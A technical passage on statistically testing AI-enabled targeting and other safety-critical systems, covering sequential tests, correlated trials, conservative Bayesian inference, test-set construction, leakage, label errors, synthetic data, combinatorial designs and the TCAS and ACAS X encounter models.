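Littlewood and Strigini (1997) explain in their *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* for the European Space Agency that, under reasonable assumptions, software that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of doing so for the same period again.

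### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials can be wasteful when a system is obviously good or bad. But testers who keep checking an ordinary confidence bound and stop as soon as it looks favourable will pass too many bad systems. Sequential tests account for repeated checking.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. Suppose a false alarm rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.02% is good. The testers keep a running ratio that starts at 1. Each harmless object that the system handles correctly multiplies the ratio by 0.9998 / 0.999, or about 1.0008, because that result is slightly more likely with a good system than with an unacceptable one. Each false alarm multiplies it by 0.0002 / 0.001, or 0.2. The system passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

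With no false alarms, the system passes after about 3,740 trials, about 750 more than a zero-failure test requires. Each false alarm raises the number of trials needed to pass by about 2,010, and three within about the first 2,290 trials end the test with a rejection. An unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the testers check the results.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to a different quantity, the probability that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The method works like a series of bets that this probability is already below some value. The bets lose money when a new kind of failure appears and gain when none does, and large winnings count as evidence that few unknown kinds remain. The method also gives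 some weight to bets that start later, so that the many discoveries early in a test do not delay the result for long.

One test used about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the bound on unseen failures below 10%. Using a cheap automated judge, and carefully labeling only some sessions, reduced the number of careful labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

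A 10% chance of a new kind of failure would be far too high for a weapon. The bound also leaves out failures that testers already know about, so a system that always mistakes water tankers for launchers could still get a good result once testers have seen it make that mistake. The method also assumes that test cases arise as they will in use, or differ from real cases in a known way, and an enemy can easily make that assumption false. Still, it gives testers a rule for deciding when they have searched long enough for unknown faults, which zero-failure tests do not.

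### Why a thousand frames of one truck are not a thousand trials

All these formulas assume independent trials. Suppose a tester films one truck for 3,000 frames, sees no false alarm and claims a false alarm rate below 0.1%. If a fault makes the system flag 20% of trucks in every frame they appear in, and never flag the others, the system would pass this test 80% of the time.

Statisticians often describe the loss with an effective sample size. If each vehicle contributes m frames and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same vehicle, then the m frames are worth about

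m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. The table applies this to a test with 1,000 frames of each of 300 trucks.

| Correlation between frames | Effective trials per truck | Effective trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 600 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes 99% of the apparent sample, and filming for longer hardly helps, because each truck can never count as more than 1 / ρ independent trials. The formula is only a rough guide for rare errors, and a test without failures gives no estimate of ρ, since there are no errors to compare. It is safer to count each truck as one trial and to call it a failure if the system raises a false alarm at any point while tracking it.

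Littlewood and Strigini list reasons why successive runs of ordinary software fail together. A first failure may corrupt stored data, or may indicate that the computer is overloaded. In control software, the inputs change gradually, so a program that fails on one input will probably fail on the next. Testers who ignore this will tend to underestimate the failure rate. The guidelines recommend choosing longer trials, such as a whole mission phase, that are independent of one another in use.

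Trials on different vehicles can be dependent too. Three hundred trucks of one model, parked in one desert on one afternoon, may provide little more evidence than a few trucks would. The 41,000 sorties of 2003 included many flights by the same types of aircraft along the same return routes, so replaying them all would give fewer than 41,000 independent trials.

### Limits that testing cannot reach

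Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Proving that a system meets this limit would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous running on one machine. Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

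Self-driving cars pose the same problem at a less extreme limit. US driving causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

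Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a program at Bell Labs whose developers corrected each fault before testing continued. Each further gain in reliability took more testing than the one before. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

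Errors in the choice of test cases also matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a test leaves out a situation that arises once in 100,000 cases and always causes a failure, the omission hardly affects a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, but it makes a claimed rate of one in a million too low by a factor of about ten.

Testing a system in parts does not by itself reduce the number of trials. In the earlier example of a month with 13,000 targets, the software was allowed only one false alarm in 13 million harmless objects, which would take 39 million clean trials to verify. Adding an independent check that lets through one false alarm in 1,000 raised the software's own limit to 76 per million, which takes only about 39,000. But the check must also be tested, on 2,995 false alarms from the software, and software that produces 76 per million has to examine about 39 million harmless objects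 to supply them. Testers can get false alarms faster by lowering the alert threshold, but then they are assuming that these resemble the ones the check will face in use. They are also assuming that the two parts' errors are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli found problematic even for programs that separate teams had written.

Testing is still worthwhile. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had more than a one in 100 chance of appearing on any mission, so a modest amount of realistic testing would very probably have revealed it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory, writes that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Whether it is practical depends on the number of trials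 required. Testing on a few thousand independent trucks is feasible for a tool that proposes targets at a 0.1% limit, but testing on 39 million is not.

Proof can replace some of the trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program for which a proof rules out failure on all but a small share of inputs, so testers need to sample only that share. If the share is one in 1,000, showing that the program meets a limit of one in a billion takes about three million runs instead of three billion. Nobody can prove that a neural network will recognise every truck, but engineers may be able to verify a simple rule that blocks firing inside a safe return corridor. If the corridor covers 90% of harmless tracks, the battery's test needs about 120,000 tracks, all outside the corridor, instead of 1.2 million.

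### What earlier evidence can save

The zero-failure formula does not account for anything known before the test. With Bayesian methods, an assessor can include that knowledge by stating how likely various failure rates seem beforehand (the prior) and updating this with the test results. But when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can defend a probability curve covering every possible rate.

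Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way round this that they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the system meets a strict engineering goal. The method then searches all priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no failures in n trials, the resulting confidence that the true rate is within the limit p is

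a(1 − g)ⁿ / (a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ),

where g is the engineering goal and a is the prior confidence that the system meets it. The worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a rate just above the limit, where bad systems are hardest to tell from acceptable ones.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. Given 90% prior confidence that the cars met this goal, 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that they were as safe as human drivers, but given 10% prior confidence, 476 million were needed. Kalra and Paddock's figure was 275 million.

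The same formula gives these figures for a battery with a limit of 2.5 per million and a goal 100 times stricter.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean tracks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08 million |
| 50% | 1.19 million |
| 90% | 302,000 |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows the weakness. An assessor who is already 95% sure does not need the test, and one who is 90% sure needs it to add only five percentage points. If the evidence justified at most 50% confidence before the test, 302,000 clean tracks would leave the worst-case confidence at 68%.

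Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. It could also come from how often similar systems that passed the same checks later proved sound. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), by Dong, Huang and colleagues, including some from the British defence laboratory, estimates a classifier's error rate by combining how often each type of input occurs with how well the classifier withstands small changes to that input. Such estimates could support a prior, but few targeting systems have a long enough record to justify 90% confidence in a rate of one false alarm per 40 million tracks.

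If failures occur during the test, the conservative method can lose its advantage and require more testing than the ordinary statistical method. To show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers despite 43 deaths in testing, it needed 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as the ordinary method.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that it also matters whether the records separate false alarms from misses. Suppose an assessor has evidence about the total error rate but cannot rule out that the system practically never raises a false alarm. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence rests on the system being of that kind. A single false alarm then reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor whose log shows only "one failure" would wrongly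 conclude that more failure-free trials could restore confidence.

In one model, the assessor is not certain that the trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that the test stayed in easy conditions.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that some safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, treat any changed program as a new one that must be evaluated from scratch, because even a small correction may introduce a fault of unknown size. There is even less reason to trust earlier results after a neural network is retrained, because retraining may correct an error with tankers but create one with buses.

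A steady trend of improvement does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can become more reliable on average while individual updates make it worse, and safety depends only on the latest version. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until failures began.

Trials of the old version can still provide some evidence about the new one if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much. To scale their results to the battery, suppose the old version has processed 302,000 tracks without a false alarm and has reached 95% confidence. If the new version is certain to be no worse, it needs no further trials. At 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs about 83,000 clean tracks of its own. At 80%, it needs about 740,000, which is more than the old version needed, because the strong prior confidence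 applied to the old version and carries over to the new one only if the new one is no worse, which is uncertain.

The same reasoning applies when the software is unchanged but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars going from autumn and winter into spring and summer, where there may be reason to expect conditions to be no more dangerous. A military unit that moves to a new front will seldom have reason to expect this, particularly if the enemy there has had time to study the system.

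Comparing versions directly is a faster way to find new faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe running an old and a new system on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. With recorded radar tracks, this could take hours instead of years. But it cannot reveal errors that both versions make. And if the developers have used the same recordings to correct the model, a clean result on them no longer counts as 1.2 million independent trials.

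## How to build the test data

An error-free run of 1.2 million tracks is weak evidence if the tracks came from the wrong kinds of aircraft, or if nobody knows for certain which of them were hostile. The trial counts are based on the assumptions that the test objects are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use and that their labels are right. Most of the work of building a test set goes into making both assumptions roughly true.

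### Four datasets, one of them withheld

The U.S. Department of Defense manual for operational tests sorts data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning settings during development | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can do | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic operations | No |

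Developers need the first two sets to build a model, and sharing the third lets both sides measure the model in the same way. But a shared set can become a less reliable test even if developers never train on it. If version 6 wrongly flags eleven tankers in the shared set and version 7 flags none, the developers will keep version 7, even if it is no better with tankers elsewhere. After dozens of such choices, even if all were made honestly, the score partly measures how well the model suits those particular images.

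The independent test set shares no items with the other three sets. It follows existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and mixes familiar kinds of example with new ones. It also allows for spurious or faulty inputs. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the set, and the testers keep it from the developers. The set becomes less useful as an independent test if the testers tell the developers which objects the system got wrong, so they should report only totals or replace every item whose details they disclose.

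### Which harmless objects to include

Before collecting data, testers need to define the population as every object the system will examine in use, in stated places and seasons, through a stated sensor. They must also decide what counts as harmless. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested off-the-shelf detectors on new military imagery, but merged civilian and military vehicles into one class so that models trained on civilian images could be included. This merged class can show whether a detector finds vehicles, but not how often it raises false alarms on civilian ones, because a bus reported as a "vehicle" counts as correct.

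Testers need to choose harmless objects as carefully as targets, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only from the harmless ones. A random sample of real traffic has the right mix of objects but few of the rare ones that matter most. Testers can instead collect equal numbers of each type and then weight the results to match the real mix, as in this hypothetical test.

| Group | Share of harmless traffic | Number tested | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
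|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars and trucks | 90% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Water tankers and cranes | 9% | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| Ambulances and buses | 1% | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% |

The raw rate is 72 in 9,000, or 0.8%, but that would be the rate on a road where a third of the traffic is ambulances and buses. Weighting each group by its real share of traffic gives 0.27%. On a supply route where tankers and cranes make up 40% of the traffic and ordinary vehicles 59%, the same results give 0.86%. Testers who keep the groups separate can recalculate the rate for each new place without running a new test, provided that the rate within each group stays the same.

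The look-alikes in the test data should include some that the developers have never seen. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained networks to identify ten kinds of target in radar images and reject everything else. Some look-alikes appeared in training, marked as objects to reject, and others appeared only in the test. The best simple average of 25 networks identified 92% of targets correctly when the test contained only targets. When it also had to reject look-alikes, it classified only 74% of all objects correctly, and many of its errors were look-alikes that it mistook for one of two kinds of target.

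Protected people and objects need their own groups, and examples of some are hard to collect. A soldier who raises his hands was a lawful target a few seconds earlier, and a still picture may not show the change. The test item therefore has to be a video with a label that changes at a recorded moment. Actors would probably play the scene. A school can look like any other building, so its test item should include the records that the system or its users would consult. Civilian aircraft are easier because recorded radar tracks are plentiful. Testers can remove the transponder replies from some tracks to cover cases like the Tornado's.

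The test data also needs a minimum number of examples from each group. If one in 2,000 harmless objects is an ambulance, a system that flags every ambulance adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall false-alarm rate and could still meet a limit of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the system flags fewer than 0.1% of ambulances, testers would need 2,995 different ambulances and no false alarms, and few armies could film that many. With 59 ambulances and no false alarms, they could claim only that the rate is below 5%, so they would need another safeguard for ambulances, such as a person who checks every alert.

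### Leakage

Training data can leak into a test even when the training and test sets share no images. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector trained on US Army infrared footage of four vehicles. For each vehicle and distance, the collection has one minute of video by day and one by night, at 30 frames a second. Test images at the training distances therefore came from the same videos as the training images, and some were probably recorded within a thirtieth of a second of a training image.

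At those distances, 1 to 2.5 km, the detector's mean average precision, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 99.6%. At 3 km, for which it had no training images, the score was 37.7%, ranging from 16.3% for the civilian pickup to 62.2% for the tank. A vehicle looks only about a sixth smaller at 3 km than at 2.5 km, so distance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

To prevent this kind of leakage, testers should divide the data by vehicle, site and day before anyone extracts frames, so that all recordings of one truck go into the same set.

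An image's background can also leak the answer. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed images of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and researchers have long tested SAR recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99.1% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out everything, including the vehicle, except a border 16 pixels wide in both the training and test images. The network still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had traced the effect to ground clutter shared by the training and test images. Blanking out the object takes little work, and testers could ask for this check with any image classifier.

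### Results under changed conditions

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, made the general argument for testing outside the training distribution, on inputs unlike those the model learned from. Developers usually test on a random part of their data that they held back from training, so a good score is little evidence of how the system will perform in conditions unlike those in the data. Lohn argued that testers must estimate how often and how far real conditions will depart from the training data, and how well the system performs at each distance.

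Suppose 90% of harmless objects appear in familiar conditions, where the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Another 9% appear in somewhat different conditions, where the rate is 1%, and the last 1% appear in very different conditions, where it is 20%. The overall rate is 0.38%, nearly four times what a test in familiar conditions would show, and the 1% of objects in very different conditions cause more than half of the false alarms.

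Lohn also thought people exaggerated how suddenly AI fails. He degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blur and noise, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased, although many small obstructions, like snowflakes, lowered it more than a single large obstruction covering the same area.

Recent radar results show much larger losses. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and compared ten recognition methods. The table gives the best result for each kind of change. Random guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5%.

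| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the radar's view | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

These figures overstate how well any single method performs, because the best method differed between several of the rows. A buyer who chose the method that scored 96.4% on the random split would have got only 19.5% in new scenes. The 96.4% is probably too high as well. As Shaya notes, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both the training and test data.

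In Shaya's test on the same data, accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. The effect of viewing steepness looks more like Lohn's gradual decline. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

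Another of Shaya's experiments matters more for false alarms. The network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. In testing, it identified 9% of the images of those ten types correctly and labeled 89.5% as one of the 30. If the 30 types had been launchers and the ten had been civilian trucks, the network would have labeled most of the truck images as launchers.

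These accuracy figures can't be converted into false-alarm rates, because every object in these benchmarks belongs to a known type and the software only has to identify which one. They do show that a test set drawn from the developers' own collection can overstate performance several times over.

### The age of the data

Conditions also change with time. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of studies of radar target recognition still use MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles collected 30 years ago. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a "data card" for each dataset that records its source, purpose, known limitations and collection dates.

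Each building in the test data needs its own date, rather than one date for the whole dataset. The Minab school once stood inside a military compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites reports that targeting staff used an image about seven years old that did not show the school.

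A letter from Senator Kaine's office adds that staff had continued to revalidate the school as a target, so the date of the last review could have been recent even though the evidence was old. Each record needs the date of the newest *observation* that supports its label.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that analysts updated mobile and high-threat sites first, which left fixed places like the school largely unchecked. A test set drawn from well-kept records would miss these cases. Testers should deliberately include old records, some of which they know to be wrong. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected their targeting software, Maven, to notice outdated intelligence. Testing it on a few dozen outdated records with known answers would have shown whether it could.

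### How wrong labels limit the measurement

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 objects labelled harmless, but 1% of them are launchers. The system detects 95% of launchers and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless objects. It therefore raises 99 false alarms on the 99,000 harmless objects and 950 correct alerts on the 1,000 mislabelled launchers. Because of the wrong labels, all 1,049 alerts are counted as false alarms, which gives a rate of 1.05%, more than ten times the true rate. A zero-failure test of 2,995 objects from this set would include about 30 mislabelled launchers, and a good system would fail the test because it detected them.

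If e is the share of wrong labels among objects marked harmless, F the true false-alarm rate and D the detection rate, then

measured rate = F × (1 − e) + D × e.

To keep the second term below a tenth of a 0.1% limit, no more than about one label in 9,500 can be wrong. For Patriot's limit of 2.5 per million, the maximum would be about one wrong label in four million.

Nobody labels that accurately, but testers can re-examine every alert. In this example, they would check 1,049 objects instead of 100,000 and remove the 950 errors.

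Checking only the alerts corrects only the labelling mistakes that count against the system. If the labellers and the system both mistake a water tanker for a launcher, the false alarm is recorded as a correct detection and nobody rechecks it. So testers should also have people who haven't seen either answer recheck a random sample of the cases where label and system agree. Blurred images tend to mislead more than one labeller, so two who each err 1% of the time are likely to both be wrong in more than the 0.01% of cases expected if their errors were independent.

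The best labels come from the people who parked the vehicles. Even with deployment records and ordinary photographs, Liu and colleagues needed 14 labellers and two inspectors for about four months. They left out some vehicles that were too heavily hidden to label, although a system in the field would have to deal with them. Routine data cleaning can also remove difficult cases. The Department of Defense guidebook lists removing outliers as a possible step in data preparation, but in a test set the outliers may be the cases most likely to cause a false alarm.

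### Establishing the truth in combat

Labels are hardest to get for real strikes. More than four months after the Minab strike, published death tolls still differed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, while Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children. That strike hit a known building with witnesses and years of satellite images, whereas a strike on a truck on a desert road may leave nothing to examine.

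Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and later confirms that 600 hit valid targets and 10 did not. The other 390 remain unresolved. Dropping them gives an error rate of 10 in 610, or 1.6%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

A random sample narrows the range. If investigators study 50 of the 390 unresolved strikes thoroughly and find five wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for all 1,000 strikes is about 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 10%. They must choose the 50 at random because the strikes that draw complaints are not typical. These investigations require staff, and the Pentagon has cut them. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts, according to Straight Arrow News.

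The evidence should also come from outside the process that chose the target. An analyst who reviews a strike using the same outdated image and database entry will probably repeat the original mistake. Site visits, other sensors and local witnesses are better sources, although the attacker often can't reach the site and witnesses may have reasons to mislead.

Strike records also cover only objects that somebody attacked. They can help estimate precision, but they contain neither the launchers that the system missed nor the harmless trucks that it correctly ignored. A force can fill part of this gap by following a random sample of objects that it does not strike. Watching a truck unload vegetables at a market, for example, gives a more reliable label than examining a wreck.

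### What synthetic data can add

Simulated images can show objects and situations that testers can't easily film, such as a rare launcher seen from every side or an ambulance under fire. Their labels are also correct, because the simulator records what it puts in each image. But the simulator may leave out whatever causes the system's errors on real images.

In tests by Flynn and colleagues, a network trained only on simulated radar images identified 43% of real targets correctly, and adding 250 real images to the training data raised this to 86%. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy to 92% with the real images but lowered it to 35% without them. Averaging didn't help the simulation-only networks because all 25 had learned from the same flawed simulation.

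Even a good match between simulated and real images may not carry over to the field. SAMPLE, a public set of paired real and simulated radar images, covers only viewing directions from 10 to 80 degrees. Its makers also used detailed information about the actual vehicles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) calls this a very favourable scenario that is unlikely in operations.

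Testers can check synthetic data by comparing their statistics with those of real data. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests principal components analysis, which finds the main ways the items in a dataset differ. If the results for real and simulated images are very different, the simulation probably has a flaw. Similar results are weaker evidence that the simulation is sound, because a detail that triggers false alarms may hardly affect the statistics.

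Another check is whether the data are useful for training. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) turned colour photographs into artificial infrared images, added them to a detector's training data and tested the detector on real infrared images from datasets that the image generator had not learned from. This is a sensible way to judge training data, but test data must meet a stricter standard because the system has to make the same mistakes on them as on real images.

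To check for that, testers can recreate real test objects in the simulator and compare the classifier's scores for each real and simulated pair. False-alarm counts are too small to compare. With 300 harmless trucks and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, testers would expect only 0.3 false alarms on the real images. If the simulated trucks consistently score lower than the real ones, tests on simulated images will underestimate the false-alarm rate. It also helps to run the same scenes through a second simulator built on different principles. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses two such simulators for training, on the grounds that recognition fails on real images partly because of simplifications in the simulation.

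The U.S. Department of Defense manual requires test plans to state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic. Testers should also report the results for each separately. A false alarm on a simulated ambulance is a good reason to film real ones in the same conditions. But 100,000 simulated ambulances tested without error should not count towards the 2,995 real ones unless paired tests have shown that the simulator reproduces the system's errors.

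## How to choose test conditions and use simulation

A test set can contain enough trucks and ambulances but show nearly all of them in dry daylight from the same height. Testers also have to choose the weather, terrain and interference for each object, and no force has the resources to test every combination.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the testers of a drone-borne target detector settle on six factors.

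| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, dust | 4 |
| Terrain | desert, farmland, woodland, town | 4 |
| Sensor angle | five steps from overhead to shallow | 5 |
| Clutter | light, moderate, heavy | 3 |
| Jamming | none, weak, strong | 3 |
| Traffic density | low, medium, high | 3 |

This short list gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1% in each of them, testers would need 2,995 harmless vehicles per combination, or about 6.5 million in total. If they can use only 3,000 vehicles, they have fewer than 1.5 per combination. Adding the four seasons and day or night would raise the number of combinations to 17,280.

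### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once, in a pattern that lets them separate the factors' effects afterwards. Suppose they reduce each of the six factors to two settings, such as clear or foggy. That leaves 64 combinations, and a standard design uses 16 of them. Each setting appears in eight of the 16, and within those eight, every other factor is split evenly between its two settings.

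If the testers film 100 vehicles in each combination, they need 1,600 vehicles, and every vehicle counts towards all six comparisons. To estimate the effect of fog, for example, they compare 800 vehicles in fog with 800 in clear weather. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline would take 5,600 vehicles for comparisons of the same size.

The smaller design can't distinguish all the combined effects of pairs of factors. If fog hurts performance only when there is also jamming, the results may look the same as if towns hurt performance only in dense traffic. With two settings per factor, testers also can't see that the detector works from overhead and from a shallow angle but fails in between. If the false-alarm rate is around 0.1%, 1,600 vehicles will produce only one or two false alarms, so testers again have to compare the classifier's scores.

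### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing searches for bad combinations. Testers choose a set of combinations in which every *pair* of settings, such as fog with strong jamming, occurs at least once. The six factors have 200 such pairs. Each combination contains 15 of them, and 25 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. Testers can do the same for triples, such as fog with strong jamming in a town.

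| Test plan | Combinations | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Vehicles per combination, from 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | 200 of 200 | at most 500 of 962 | 120 |
| Every triple | 125 | 200 of 200 | 962 of 962 | 24 |
| Everything | 2,160 | 200 of 200 | 962 of 962 | 1.4 |

Testing every pair therefore leaves almost half of the triples untried. The method works best for faults that appear every time a combination occurs, as many ordinary software bugs do, but a classifier may fail only some of the time. If a bad triple causes false alarms on 10% of vehicles, testing 24 vehicles under that triple gives a 92% chance of revealing the problem. At 1%, the chance falls to 21%.

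These tests also don't give an overall false-alarm rate, because they include as many vehicles for a rare combination of conditions as for a common one. A sensible plan would spend part of the budget searching for combinations where the system performs poorly and the rest testing a random sample of the conditions expected in use. If the search finds a weakness, testers can film more vehicles under those conditions.

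### How engineers modelled aircraft encounters

Civil aviation had a similar shortage of trials when approving TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. Near collisions are rare in service, and test pilots can't safely fly thousands of them, so engineers simulate them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) presents this work as a case study for other safety-critical systems.

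The simulations draw their cases from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move in roughly the last minute before they pass close to each other. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory built its models for US airspace.

1. The team collected raw data from 130 radars. Software joined the radar reports into tracks, merged tracks of the same aircraft from different radars and smoothed the result.
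2. For the model of traffic under air traffic control, a filter picked out pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to react. It excluded formation flights, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways and airspace reserved for special uses. Nine months of data, with 24 million flight hours, yielded 393,077 encounters.
3. From each encounter the team extracted variables such as airspeed, vertical rate, turn rate, altitude and the distance at which the aircraft passed.
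4. Software then counted how these variables depend on one another. It might count, for example, how often an aircraft that is climbing at a certain rate in a certain type of airspace is still climbing a moment later.
5. To create a new encounter, the simulator draws a starting situation from these counts, then repeatedly draws each aircraft's next movement until the two have passed.

In the fourth step, the team had to decide which dependencies between variables to include. For its model of aircraft flying without help from controllers, linking every variable to every other would have required estimating 7.7 million probabilities, far more than the data could support. Using no links would have required only 16, but the simulated aircraft would have combined manoeuvres that real aircraft rarely combine. A statistical score that weighs fit against complexity favoured a network with 9,296 probabilities.

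### The risk ratio

Espindle and colleagues used the model of controlled traffic to generate 500,000 encounters and simulated each one with and without TCAS. Their simulator ran a manufacturer's TCAS code, added altimeter errors and assumed that pilots who obey an instruction begin responding after five seconds. It counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

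The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision in an encounter, with TCAS) / P(near collision in an encounter, without TCAS).

In a million encounters where neither aircraft has TCAS, the model would produce about 3,200 near collisions. If one aircraft has TCAS version 7.0 and its pilot follows the system's instructions, the number falls to about 400, a risk ratio of 12.5%.

Espindle and colleagues simulated the same encounters with and without TCAS, so they could separate the near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused. When both aircraft have TCAS but one crew ignores its instruction, the risk ratio is 9.85%, of which 4.49 percentage points come from near collisions that TCAS caused. Test results for a missile battery need the same separation, because an overall count of lives saved could look good even if the battery shot down several friendly aircraft.

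### How much the result depends on the model

Identical TCAS software looked much worse when engineers tested it on an older model of European traffic.

| TCAS version 7.0 | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews obey | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS and one crew ignores it | 9.9% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.5% | 23.1% |

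Espindle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to level flight. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the US encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones, and the altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS to predict. But level flight can't explain the whole gap. In the US model, the risk ratio against climbing or descending aircraft without TCAS was 16.1%, so removing all level traffic would not have raised the ratio to 23.1%. The two models also differed in structure and in how their makers processed the radar data.

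The risk ratio also does not account for how often encounters happen. The US model had one encounter every 61 flight hours, and the European model had one every 431. When only one aircraft had TCAS, European traffic would have had about a quarter as many near collisions per flight hour as US traffic, despite its higher risk ratio.

### How ACAS X won approval

TCAS follows a long list of if-then rules, and a small change to one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that gives a penalty score for each possible instruction, and it chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Designers computed the table from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, with a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for alerts. They then spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and adjustments, according to Katz and colleagues.

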